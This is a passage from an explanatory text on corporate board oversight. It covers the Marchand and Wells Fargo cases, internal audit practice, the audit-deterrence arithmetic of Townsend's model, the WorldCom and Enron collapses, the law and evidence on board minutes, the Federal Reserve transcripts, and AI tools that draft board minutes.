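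In 2023 the court ruled in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. They must watch for problems in their own area and report serious warnings to the CEO or the board. That duty would matter in a case like Blue Bell's, where managers had test results that the directors didn't have. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had acted once they knew about the problem.

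### When the board gets a report and it misleads

Wells Fargo's directors received reports about the bank's main scandal, in which some branch employees met their demanding sales targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank told investors how many products its average customer held, as evidence of how well it was doing.

In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed 230 people over this. According to the report that the bank's independent directors published in 2017, the board learned only when the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016 that the total was about 5,300. That total covers about five years and runs into 2016, so it includes some dismissals from after the meeting. Still, 230 dismissals at a bank of that size could be the result of a few bad branches, whereas 5,300 suggest that something was wrong with the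 targets.

Much of the board's information about the branches came from Carrie Tolstedt, the executive who ran them. The independent directors concluded that she had played down the problem.

A percentage could make the problem look small. Wells Fargo was dismissing about 1 per cent of its branch staff each year for sales misconduct, and John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this to mean that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. But the 1 per cent included only the people the bank had caught. A national average also doesn't show whether the cases are spread evenly or concentrated in a few districts where managers push hardest.

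The sales figure, products per customer, became less informative once people's jobs depended on it. It may have been a reasonable sign of customer satisfaction while nobody was trying to raise it. When staff could raise it by opening unwanted accounts, a high number could mean happy customers or widespread fraud. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target.

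### What better reporting costs

The usual advice after *Marchand* is fairly modest. Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors Oversight* (2019), a law firm's commentary, suggests that boards identify the company's most important risks and consider asking management for regular reports on them. It also suggests making a committee directly responsible for these risks, and appointing directors or hiring consultants who understand them.

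At Blue Bell, one line in each board pack giving the number of positive listeria tests would have taken little time and might have been enough. A committee takes more. If its members met four times a year for half a day and spent another half-day preparing each time, each would spend about 32 hours per year, more than a tenth of the time a typical director has for board work. Jones Day expects the list of mission-critical risks to be short. It would need to be, because a conglomerate can't have a safety committee for every product, as a company that makes only one food can.

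Many companies also have their compliance officer, who checks that the company obeys the law, report directly to the board. This removes several layers of summary, and the CEO can't edit what the officer says. It works less well if the CEO still decides the officer's pay and promotion. The CEO may also tell the board less if it goes around her, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. German law accepts some of this risk by letting members of a listed company's audit committee get information, through the committee's chair, from the heads of departments that deal with the committee's work. The management board must then be told without delay, so a department head with bad news about his boss can't count on confidentiality.

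Directors can also visit the plants. A two-day trip takes about 16 hours of a director's year, and managers usually know she is coming. A director visiting Blue Bell might have noticed the condensation or talked to the workers who later told reporters that managers had ignored their complaints, but she could not have seen the listeria. Visits seem most useful for learning what the reports don't cover and for meeting people who might call a director later.

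More detailed figures would have exposed the faulty pump housings. The board could ask for the worst product line's figures alongside the average, though this would make the board pack longer. It would also have to change its requests from time to time, because managers will start to focus on whichever numbers the directors see.

This would apply to the listeria count too. A plant manager who wants fewer positive tests can clean the plant or test less often. After the outbreak, inspectors found that two of Blue Bell's plants had not been doing all the microbial testing they should. There is no sign that anyone did this to improve a statistic, since the board wasn't looking at one. But a board that asks for the number of positive tests should also ask how many tests the plant ran, and have someone outside the plant check both figures against the laboratory's records.

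## Internal audit

A board can send its internal auditors to check a plant's figures. They don't run the operations they examine, and they can spend weeks on a question that a director could give only an afternoon. The law doesn't require every company to have internal auditors, but companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have them. Their professional association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), sets the rules for their work. The current version, the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect in January 2025.

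### An audit of the foundry

Suppose the pump company has eight internal auditors. Their head, the chief audit executive, starts each year by listing everything they could examine, from the payroll to the foundry, and judging how much could go wrong in each. He asks directors and managers what worries them. The IIA tells him to rely on management's information about risks only if he has concluded that management handles risk well.

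A head of internal audit with a team of eight can cover perhaps 20 of the 90 items on his list in a year. The board has to approve the plan, and he has to explain why he has left out any high-risk area. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) also suggests that he name the audits he would do next with more money, so that directors can see what they are giving up.

The foundry is on the list because the company has just bought it. Two auditors spend a week learning how it works and then choose to check the rule that nobody may ship a high-pressure housing without a recorded pressure test. The foundry ships 400 of these housings a month. The auditors pick 60 of the 400 at random and ask for the test records, and find that nine of the 60 have none.

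Nine in 60 is 15 per cent, so the best estimate for the whole month is 60 untested housings, though the true number probably lies between about 30 and 90. To find out why, the auditors interview the inspectors, who explain that the new moulding sand has produced so many rejects that they no longer have time to test every housing. They pass the ones that look sound without testing them.

The auditors grade each finding by how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A housing that bursts at a chemical works could kill someone, so this finding gets the top grade. A missing signature on a canteen invoice would get the lowest. Their draft report gives the rule, what they found, the cause, the possible effect and the grade.

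Then the foundry's manager replies. He promises that by 30 September the shipping software will block any housing without a test result. He won't go back to the old sand, because it costs more. The final report has to list each action with the person responsible and the deadline. If the auditors and the manager still disagree, each side can attach a statement.

In October an auditor returns to check whether the manager has kept his promise. The software does block untested housings, but the shift supervisor has a password that overrides it and has used it 14 times in two weeks. The head of internal audit takes this to the head of manufacturing and then to the CEO. If the CEO does nothing and the head of internal audit thinks the risk is greater than the company is willing to accept, he must take it to the board, whose audit committee usually handles such matters. His job ends there, because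 the IIA leaves it to the board to decide what to do about management.

The directors now know about the sand. The foundry's own reports had averaged it away before it reached them.

### Who the auditors work for

The head of internal audit answers to the board for his audits and to a senior manager, preferably the CEO, for everyday administration. The board approves his audit plan and budget, authorises his appointment or removal, and should meet him without managers present at least once a year. Reporting to the CEO gives him some standing inside the company, which helps when a plant manager is slow to hand over records.

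Management has more influence under this arrangement than it might seem. Under the IIA's rules, the board gives senior management "input" on the auditor's performance review and pay, so management can still make the decision. The IIA also advises the auditor to tell senior management about his private talks with the board, unless that would be inappropriate, for example because the talks concern a senior manager's misconduct.

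A company that already has compliance officers and risk managers might wonder why it needs auditors too. The IIA answers this with its Three Lines Model, which divides the work as follows:

| Line | Who | At the foundry |
|---|---|---|
| First | Managers who run operations and own the risks | The foundry's manager and his inspectors |
| Second | Specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those managers | The quality department that wrote the testing rule |
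| Third | Internal auditors | The two auditors who asked for the test records |

The Institute of Internal Auditors regards a compliance officer as part of management even if she reports straight to the board, because her advice and monitoring are part of how management makes decisions. Auditors stay independent by making no management decisions and by declining to audit work they were recently responsible for. If the two auditors had written the testing rule themselves, they would have had a reason not to notice that it was failing.

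According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary by a company that sells risk-management software, British financial firms were already using "three lines of defence" in 2003. The IIA published its own model in 2013, dropped the word "defence" in 2020, and issued a revision in July 2026 that kept the same structure. Protecht is more worried about a companion paper that lets auditors do many of the things risk departments do, such as running workshops to identify risks. An auditor who helps list the risks may later have to judge whether the list was complete.

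The IIA requires safeguards in such cases. If the head of internal audit temporarily runs another department, for example, someone independent has to audit that department during that time and for a year afterwards. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for directors, cites a survey in which 80 per cent of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to independence when auditors shared responsibilities with risk departments. But they were assessing arrangements they work in, so their confidence is weak evidence.

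German internal auditors traditionally worked for the management board, and supervisory boards got their information by asking the managers. Parliament changed this after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with 1.9 billion euros missing. Since July 2021, section 107(4) of the Stock Corporation Act has let audit committee members question department heads, including the head of internal audit, through the committee's chair. The chair must share the answers with the whole committee, and managers cannot veto the enquiry.

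### Why a sample can be enough

Auditors can rarely check every record, and a random sample is good at finding common problems but likely to miss rare ones. If 5 per cent of a company's records are faulty, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 2 per cent are faulty, the chance falls to 70 per cent, and if a single record in 10,000 is false, it falls to 0.6 per cent, even if that record is worth half a billion dollars. Auditors therefore usually examine the largest items individually and sample the rest. Software can now test every record for some purposes, but it can only catch a falsehood that leaves a trace in the records.

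Auditing a sample can also deter people from lying. The economist Robert Townsend analysed a version of this problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, one person sees how a venture turned out and another must pay for a check to find out.

Suppose an investor finances a workshop and can't see its profit without paying for an audit. If the owner's payment depended on the profit she reported, and nobody audited her, she would always report whichever profit required the smallest payment. The payment therefore has to be the same for every report that the investor doesn't audit. If the investor must either always audit a given report or never audit it, the cheapest arrangement is a fixed payment, say 100, with an audit only when the owner says she can't pay it. This is roughly how a loan works, with bankruptcy as the audit. An owner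 who made 300 pays 100 without an audit. If she claims that she made only 60, the investor pays for an audit and either takes the 60 or finds that she lied.

A board that copied this by auditing only the plants that report missing their targets could overlook false reports of success. The owner in Townsend's model has to hand over 100 to avoid a check, which proves that she has the money, but a plant manager can say he met his target without handing over anything. The board therefore also needs to check some reports that give it no cause for concern.

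Townsend noted that checking reports at random can be cheaper than checking every suspicious one. How often a board would need to check depends on four quantities. Let *g* be what an executive gains from a false report, *F* the penalty if the board finds out, *p* the chance of an audit, and *d* the chance that an audit finds the falsehood. The board exposes her with probability *pd*, in which case she loses the gain and pays the penalty. Otherwise she keeps the gain. Lying doesn't pay if

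(1 − *pd*) × *g* ≤ *pd* × *F*,

which is the same as

*p* ≥ *g* / (*d*(*g* + *F*)).

If the gain is 2 and an audit finds four falsehoods in five (*d* = 0.8), the board needs the following chance of an audit:

| Penalty *F* | Chance of an audit needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1.25, which is impossible |

With a penalty of 10, the board can deter the executive while leaving almost four reports in five unaudited. With no penalty, even auditing every report wouldn't deter her, because she would still have a one in five chance of keeping the gain and would lose nothing if caught.

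This assumes that the executive cares about the penalty, knows roughly what the odds are, and weighs them rationally. Someone who is about to retire, or who expects the company to fail unless she lies, may treat even a large penalty as close to zero. It also assumes that the company takes back the gain. If she can keep her bonus after the board catches her, a penalty of 10 requires a 0.25 chance of an audit, and a penalty of 2 no longer deters her at all.

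The executive may also be able to lower her chance of being caught. If she hides the falsehood so well that an audit has only a one-in-ten chance of finding it, even a penalty of 10 and an audit of every report won't deter her. She might also be able to keep the auditors away, especially if she is a chief financial officer who controls their budget.

Once people expect audits and behave honestly, the audits find nothing and look like a waste of money, so the board is tempted to cut them. If it does, and people notice, they again have an incentive to lie.

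### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, paid other companies large fees, known as line costs, to carry its customers' calls. In 2001, when business was poor, its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had his staff start recording part of these fees as investments rather than expenses. An expense reduces profit by the full amount immediately, whereas the cost of an investment is spread over several years. Over five quarters the staff reclassified 3.85 billion dollars, 3.06 billion of it in 2001 and the rest in early 2002, so WorldCom reported profits when it should have reported losses.

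Cynthia Cooper ran the internal audit department. Susan Pulliam and Deborah Solomon reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2002 that her first warning had come that spring. The head of the wireless business complained that he had set aside $400 million for unpaid bills and Sullivan's staff had used it to raise profits. The company's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, saw no problem, but Cooper raised the matter with the audit committee. Sullivan backed down over the money but angrily told her to stay out of it in future.

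Her department mostly examined how efficiently the company ran and left the accounts to Andersen. In May one of her managers, Glyn Smith, received a newspaper article about a former employee in Texas who said he had lost his job after questioning how WorldCom recorded capital spending. Cooper brought forward an audit of capital spending. When her team asked why two sets of spending figures did not match, a finance manager said that the difference was "prepaid capacity". Nobody on the team had heard the term, and he sent them to the controller, David Myers, for an explanation.

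Gene Morse, the team's computer specialist, searched the accounting system instead. In late May he found $500 million of supposed computer spending with no invoices. He worked mostly at night so that nobody would notice the load on the servers, and he kept copies of what he found in case someone destroyed the originals. More entries turned up in other quarters.

On 11 June Sullivan asked Cooper to delay the audit until later in the year. Cooper refused, and the next day she went to the chair of the audit committee, Max Bobbitt. On 17 June she and Smith visited the accountants unannounced. Betty Vinson, who had made many of the entries, had no documents to support them. Her superior, Buford Yates, referred the auditors to Myers, who admitted that there were none.

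The audit committee took up the matter on 20 June and gave Sullivan a few days to justify the entries. He argued that WorldCom had paid for network capacity it would use later. KPMG, which had recently replaced Andersen as outside auditor, did not accept this. The board dismissed Sullivan, Myers resigned, and on 25 June the company announced that it had misstated its accounts by $3.85 billion. Its bankruptcy filing on 21 July was then the largest in American history. Investigators appointed by the board later found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries, going back to 1999.

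Cooper reported to Sullivan for most purposes, and he had influence over her budget and pay. She could continue after he told her to wait because she had direct access to the audit committee. The IIA warns in its current rules that an arrangement like hers, in which the head of internal audit reports to a finance chief and also audits his area, may weaken auditors' independence.

The case shows that internal auditors can expose a senior executive, but they could easily have failed to. The company's staff had already been recording line costs as investments for more than a year. Until that May, the chance that internal audit would examine the relevant entries was close to zero, so by the arithmetic above it could hardly have deterred Sullivan. The team also had some luck with the newspaper article, and Morse had unusually wide access to the computer system.

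### Do better auditors prevent misconduct?

Measuring how much difference internal auditors usually make requires comparing many companies rather than studying one famous case. In *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) compared 218 companies between 2000 and 2005, using 528 annual observations from an Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) survey. They scored each audit department on six features, including staff experience and training, size, and whether it reported to the audit committee.

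They then looked for signs that managers were manipulating profits. One was a gap between a company's profits and its cash flow that was larger than its business would normally explain. Another was a habit of meeting or barely beating analysts' forecasts. Companies with better audit departments showed less of both.

Ege (2015) used data from the same survey to study more serious behaviour in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* He found that companies with better internal audit departments were less likely to have a known case of misconduct by management, even after he allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. When he separated the internal auditors' competence from their independence, only competence was clearly associated with less misconduct.

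Abbott, Daugherty, Parker and Peters (2016) reached a different conclusion about independence. Their survey of chief internal auditors at large American companies linked better financial reporting to departments that were both competent and independent, and neither quality seemed to be enough alone. The findings may differ because independence is hard to measure. A researcher who recorded that Cooper had access to WorldCom's audit committee would have learned little about what happened when she used it.

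None of these studies can show that good auditors cause good behaviour, because honest executives may be more willing to pay for a strong audit department. The companies also chose to take part in the surveys, so they may care more about internal audit than most. Ege could count only misconduct that somebody had discovered. If good auditors uncover more of it, their companies will look worse than they are, and his figures could understate the benefit of good auditing.

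A better test would compare similar places with and without audits. Carcello, Eulerich, Masli and Wood (2020) came closer to this by comparing parts of an organisation that internal auditors had visited with parts they hadn't. Managers perceived a larger fall in risk in the audited parts. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because managers might feel safer after an audit even if they aren't.

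### Budgets, careers and what auditors can judge

Cooper's experience of an executive trying to steer an audit was not unusual. In *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Miller and Rittenberg report on a survey of nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. More than half said someone had directed them at least once to leave out or change an important finding. Almost half said someone had told them not to audit a high-risk area. The survey doesn't show how often they obeyed, or how often there was a good reason for the instruction.

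An executive can also discourage auditors without giving an instruction. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. An auditor who expects to work at the foundry in two years has a reason to go easy on its manager. Christ, Masli, Sharp and Wood (2015) found that companies with this practice tended to have worse financial reporting, although some safeguards appeared to help. But people who know the business also make better-informed auditors. A board could keep some of that benefit by rotating the junior staff but making the head of internal audit a permanent position.

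Directors can protect the auditors' budget by approving it themselves. But they usually approve a figure that the head of internal audit has already discussed with management, and to avoid an argument he may have asked for less than he needs. It would help if directors asked him in private what he wanted to audit but couldn't.

Auditors' independence is of little use if they don't understand what they are auditing. The team at the foundry could see that pressure tests were missing, but they might not know whether the test used the right pressure or whether the sand was really to blame. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal for companies that develop advanced AI, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn that internal audit teams may lack expertise in technical risks. They note that most industries also bring in outside specialists, and that AI developers already do so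 to test their models. The pump company could hire a metallurgist for a week, but its auditors would have to know enough to realise that they need one.

Auditors also find it easier to judge whether people followed a procedure than whether they made a good decision. In the IIA's method, a finding is a gap between a criterion and what the auditors observe. "Nobody may ship an untested housing" is a clear criterion. For the 400-million-euro foundry purchase, the available criteria would be things like whether the company obtained a valuation, the right people signed, and the directors received their papers on time, and the purchase could meet them all and still be a mistake.

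Good auditors could go somewhat further by comparing the May board paper with the finance team's working files and testing whether the expected savings depended on an unrealistic price for iron. They could also ask what evidence the company had that a rival was about to bid, though there may be none on file for a rumour heard over lunch.

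## Minutes and the written record

An auditor reviewing the foundry purchase would also ask for the minutes of the May meeting where the directors approved it. After a few years the minutes may be the only account of a meeting, because directors forget what they said and throw away their own notes.

### Who writes them and what the law requires

The company secretary usually takes notes during a board meeting and turns them into draft minutes. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes this process at Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. The secretary took notes, often by hand, and later sent a draft to management, the directors and the lawyers. The directors approved it at a later meeting. Executives could therefore comment on the official account of how the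 board had dealt with their own proposals.

The law says fairly little about what the secretary must write:

| | Germany (supervisory board) | United Kingdom | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Stock Corporation Act, section 107(2) | Companies Act 2006, sections 248 and 249 | General Corporation Law, section 142 |
| Content | Place, date, participants, agenda, resolutions and the essential content of the discussion | All proceedings at directors' meetings | The proceedings of directors' meetings |
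| Who signs | The chair | The chair of that meeting or the next, if the minutes are to serve as evidence | Not specified |
| How long to keep them | Not specified | At least ten years | Not specified |

If a British company fails to keep minutes, its officers commit an offence. Once the chair has signed the minutes, a court presumes that the meeting was properly held unless someone proves otherwise. In Germany, a supervisory board's resolution remains valid even if the minutes are defective, and any member of the board can demand a copy of them.

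Only the German statute expressly requires the minutes to include the substance of the discussion. Elsewhere, a director who disagrees with a decision may have to insist that the minutes record the disagreement. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards should minute any concerns about the company's management that they can't resolve. In Delaware, a director who opposes an unlawful dividend can escape personal liability for it by having his dissent entered in the minutes.

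### The foundry purchase in four sentences

The pump company's secretary might write this about the 400-million-euro purchase:

> The chief executive presented the paper on the proposed acquisition of the foundry, which the directors had received in advance. The bank presented its valuation. The directors discussed the strategic rationale, the price and the main risks, and management answered their questions. After full discussion, the board unanimously approved the acquisition at a price of up to 400 million euros.

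The discussion took ninety minutes. Suppose one director asked which competitor wanted the foundry, and the CEO said she would rather not name it. Another asked why the company couldn't just sign a longer supply contract. The finance chief started to answer, but the CEO moved on to the next slide. A third director thought the price was too high and voted for the purchase anyway, because everyone else seemed content.

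Someone reading the minutes five years later could learn who attended, which papers they had, what price limit they set and how they voted, but not that the CEO had avoided a question or that one director had doubts. If the rival bid turned out to be imaginary, the CEO might claim she had warned the board it was only a rumour. The director who asked about it might remember the exchange differently, and the minutes wouldn't show who was right.

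A German secretary should probably include the question about the supply contract. But people can disagree about what was essential, and the secretary has to choose words that the chair will sign.

Even minutes this short clearly record what the board decided. The foundry's seller would want proof that the CEO had authority to sign, and the company could send an extract from the minutes. If she then agreed to pay 430 million, the minutes would show that she had exceeded her authority. The directors also approve the minutes at the next meeting, so they can correct mistakes while they still remember what happened.

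Minutes also help directors prove that they were informed, which they must be for the business judgment rule to protect them. The secretary therefore notes that the directors had the paper in advance, that the bank attended and that managers answered questions. These notes are weaker evidence than they look, because a secretary can write "after full discussion" whether the directors spent an hour on the purchase or three minutes. But leaving a subject out can hurt directors, as it hurt Blue Bell's in *Marchand*. Companies therefore have good reason to mention the biggest risks in their minutes, which takes much less effort than discussing them properly.

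### What shareholders can see

Outsiders who can obtain a board's minutes can also use them to reconstruct what directors knew. British and German shareholders generally have no right to see board minutes, although German shareholders can question the managers at the annual meeting. In Delaware, by contrast, Section 220 of the General Corporation Law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing need some credible evidence of it but don't have to prove it. The shareholder in *Marchand* used this right before suing.

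The older version of section 220 did not define "books and records", so shareholders often asked for emails as well. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed an investor in Palantir, a software company, to see emails because the company had conducted the relevant business by email. A board that kept proper minutes had a better chance of persuading a court that the minutes were enough.

In March 2025 Delaware amended the section to limit inspection mainly to formal documents, including the company's charter and by-laws, annual financial statements, minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials the board received "in connection with" its actions. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular record is necessary.

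If the pump company were incorporated in Delaware, a shareholder who suspected that the CEO had bought the foundry to increase her own pay could probably get the minutes, the May paper and the bank's valuation. The shareholder would be less likely to get the quarterly slides, because the board took no action on them. The documents most likely to reveal the CEO's motive are her emails to the banker and the finance team's work on the two alternatives, but the shareholder normally couldn't get these without strong evidence.

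The amendment doesn't cover demands that shareholders made on or before 17 February 2025. The Court of Chancery therefore applied the old law in May 2025, when it ruled that an Amazon shareholder had enough evidence to justify investigating possible breaches of competition law. The statute doesn't define "compelling need", so its effect will depend largely on how strictly judges interpret that term.

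### What Enron's directors had been told

The Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron had far greater powers than a shareholder has. It issued more than 50 subpoenas, and its staff reviewed over 350 boxes of documents, including the available minutes and presentations of the board and its finance and audit committees. The staff interviewed 13 past and present directors for three to eight hours each. The directors seemed to suggest that Enron's collapse had surprised them as much as it had surprised anyone else.

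Enron's documents make it harder to believe that its directors had no warning of its problems. In October 2000 the finance committee received a presentation showing that about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets belonged to affiliates left out of its financial statements. In April 2001 another presentation classed 10 per cent of the company's investment portfolio as "troubled" and a further 54 per cent as performing below expectations. By August the troubled share had risen to 45 per cent. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found that the audit committee had heard in February 1999 that Enron's accounting practices "push limits".

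Enron's board three times approved an arrangement that let the chief financial officer run private investment funds that did business with the company. Enron's revenue rose from $40 billion in 1999 to $100 billion in 2000, and apparently no director questioned the figure. At a meeting in October 2001, the directors heard about an $800 million charge against earnings and an anonymous letter warning of problems. The directors whom the staff interviewed said they left the meeting thinking the company was still on track.

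The most damaging figures came from the slides. Investigators would have learned almost nothing from a line in the minutes such as "the committee reviewed the investment portfolio." But they could use the minutes to link a presentation to a particular meeting and the directors who attended it.

This evidence proves what the directors received, but not what they understood. They spent between two hours and two days preparing for a meeting, and committee meetings generally lasted one or two hours. The subcommittee accepted that executives had sometimes misled the directors. It also already knew that Enron had collapsed when it picked about a dozen warnings out of more than a million pages. Time's *Enron's Board Games* quoted a lawyer for the board who called the report "very unfair". Even without hindsight, though, a director who saw the troubled share of the portfolio more than quadruple in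 four months had reason to ask why.

### Eleven boards, word by word

Enron's directors could recall only two times in many years that anyone had voted against a proposal. An outsider usually can't tell whether such a board is timid or settles its disagreements before the vote. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had an unusual chance to find out in *What do boards really do?* (2013) because they obtained detailed minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake.

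These minutes were uncensored and included what each person said. They covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, from one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv read the 4,758 pages and classified 2,459 decisions and updates by hand. She noted whether the directors had asked for more information, proposed something of their own or been offered a choice, and whether they had voted as the CEO wanted. She checked her coding at least twice, but no second person coded the minutes independently.

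| What the boards did | How often |
|---|---|
| Discussed supervision rather than running the business | About two-thirds of issues |
| Received more than one option | 1% of issues |
| Asked for further information or an update | 8% of issues |
| Took an initiative of their own | 8.1% of issues |
| Disagreed with the CEO, wholly or partly | 2.5% of votes |

In 63 per cent of meetings, the directors asked for information, took an initiative or declined to follow the CEO on at least one matter, although their votes alone make them seem very passive. The share of issues on which they asked for information ranged from 1 per cent at one company to 21 per cent at another.

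The working paper *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) describes two boards that each thought their CEO's proposed budget was much too high. One made its CEO prepare a new budget. At the other company, the CEO said he would regard interference in the budget as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget unchanged. Ordinary minutes would probably record the second board's meeting as a discussion followed by an approval, as they would if every director had supported the budget.

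At another company, the CEO had to find a new strategic partner. He kept the directors informed about the negotiations, then chose a partner himself and reported his choice to them as an update. Two meetings later, the board formally approved only the legal papers. Someone who read only the resolutions might think the directors had chosen the partner.

Even these detailed records were incomplete. One company's operating figures became so bad that its CEO stopped reporting them to the board. Some directors later let him know he was no longer welcome, and he found another job. The company announced that he had decided to accept a new position. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had to interview directors to get the full story, because much of it took place outside the boardroom.

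Other boards may behave differently. The state wholly owned nine of the 11 companies, ministers appointed the directors, and a director typically earned between 185 and 350 dollars per meeting. Directors with more money at stake might work harder for shareholders. The low rate of disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a CEO may never propose what she knows her directors will reject.

### Why not write everything down?

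Detailed minutes take time to check. The Israeli ones averaged about 430 pages per company for the year. A director who spent two minutes on each page would need about 14 hours, or nearly 5 per cent of the 300 hours she might have for the job. That's a nuisance but manageable, so most boards must have other reasons for preferring a summary.

Fear of lawsuits is one reason minutes leave out directors' doubts. A careless remark can look bad in court, so lawyers who review draft minutes have good reason to remove it, and they may also remove a serious doubt for the same reason. Doubts are also harder to word than decisions. Directors rarely argue over "the board approved", but every director may want to change a sentence about who was worried and how much.

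Delay in approving minutes is also a problem because later events may change how people want to describe the meeting. In a 2007 case about the sale of Netsmart, a software company, the Delaware Court of Chancery noted that the directors had approved a batch of minutes after shareholders had sued, and said this did not inspire confidence.

Boards also worry that people will speak less freely if someone writes down every word. Alan Greenspan made this argument to Congress in 1993 as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He said that publishing its policy discussions would reduce them to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He soon had to publish them, which gave economists a rare chance to test his prediction.

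### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Since the 1970s, its staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. They transcribed almost everything and kept a copy before reusing the tapes. Members believed the staff erased the tapes, and most learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect everything they said from then on to be published the same way.

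*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the meetings before and after this discovery. (Prat's own theory predicts that watching people can make them conform.) The main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and follows the 19 members who were serving when the news came out. It treats two parts of each meeting separately. Members first describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared material. Then Greenspan proposes a policy and the others respond, which requires more improvisation.

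The researchers counted the words, statements, questions and numbers in each member's remarks. They also used software to group words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, such as inflation and trade. They used these topics to measure how many subjects each member raised, how closely they followed the rest of the committee, and how much their language resembled that of members who had previously disagreed with Greenspan.

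After 1993, members quoted 53 per cent more numbers when they discussed the economy. When they discussed policy, they spoke 30 per cent more words but asked 29 per cent fewer questions, down from about 1.4 per member per meeting to about one. They were apparently reading out longer prepared statements and arguing less.

The transcripts may not have caused all of this. The economy changed during those years, and the Federal Reserve's staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore checked whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. People without an established reputation should care more about being quoted, while a change in the economy should affect everyone. The table shows the extra change in a newer member's behaviour after 1993, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years' experience at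 the Federal Reserve. Each figure is a percentage of the committee's earlier average.

| | Discussing the economy | Discussing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Subjects raised | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower range |

So the newer members seem to have prepared better and then avoided drawing attention to themselves. Their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan's proposal also rose, by 3.5 per cent relative to experienced members. That increase is small, and it comes from a statistical prediction based on the subjects they discussed. When the researchers used an earlier count of disagreements, made by a person reading the transcripts, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis as if the change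 had happened in October 1990 and found almost no effects, so the newer members were probably not already changing in this way.

Better preparation should improve a committee's decisions, while greater conformity should worsen them. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the subjects a member raised turned up later in what others said. After 1993, newer members had more influence of this kind on the committee, and on Greenspan in particular at the following meeting. They conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity. But a subject can spread through a committee without improving its decisions, and the researchers did not test whether the committee chose better interest rates.

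A company's board might benefit less from transcripts. The committee's members work on the economy full time and have staff to help them, while a part-time director may have no time to prepare more. Directors can also be sued over their decisions, so they might fear a transcript more. Still, having to speak on the record might at least lead directors to read the board pack before the meeting.

### When software takes the notes

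Software can now transcribe every board meeting and draft the minutes for very little money. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes an executive at IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, who said that boards mostly use AI to summarise their papers and tidy up minutes.

The commission responsible for Germany's corporate governance code, the Regierungskommission Deutscher Corporate Governance Kodex, encourages some use of AI for board minutes. Its paper *The use of artificial intelligence within the supervisory board* (2026) lists drafting minutes among the routine tasks that AI can take over. The commission warns boards to use publicly available chatbots only for general, non-confidential questions, and it wants companies to provide secure tools. Board members remain responsible and have to check the results. The guidance is not binding and gives no specific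 advice on recording or transcribing meetings.

Little changes when a secretary asks a secure AI system to improve her own draft, because she still chooses what to include. If the system works from a recording, the company has a second, much fuller account of the meeting, which someone suing it can try to obtain and compare with the approved minutes. *Using AI in the boardroom* (PwC, 2025) advises boards to recognise that their prompts and the AI's output may be retained. A director who typed "Is the CEO hiding something about the rival bid?" could leave a record of a suspicion she never mentioned at the meeting.

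The company could delete each recording once the directors had approved the minutes, as the Federal Reserve's members thought their staff were doing. With modern software, deleting the recording may not be enough, because the supplier may keep a copy and the system may have emailed a summary to everyone who attended. An American company that expects a lawsuit must preserve any relevant records it has, so it needs to set a deletion policy before a dispute arises.

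Someone also has to compare the draft minutes with what people meant. Software can attribute a question to the wrong director or record a suggestion as a decision, and a busy chair might sign the draft because it reads well.

A transcript of the May meeting would have preserved the CEO's refusal to name the rival bidder. But if she had known the software was recording her, she might have prepared a smoother answer, and the director might not have asked.

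## The duty to explain a decision

The directors couldn't learn which rival wanted the foundry even from a full transcript of the May meeting. To find out, they need a CEO who must answer their questions and who knows that they can act on the answers.

### One exchange about the foundry

This arrangement is called accountability. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify her conduct. The forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences.

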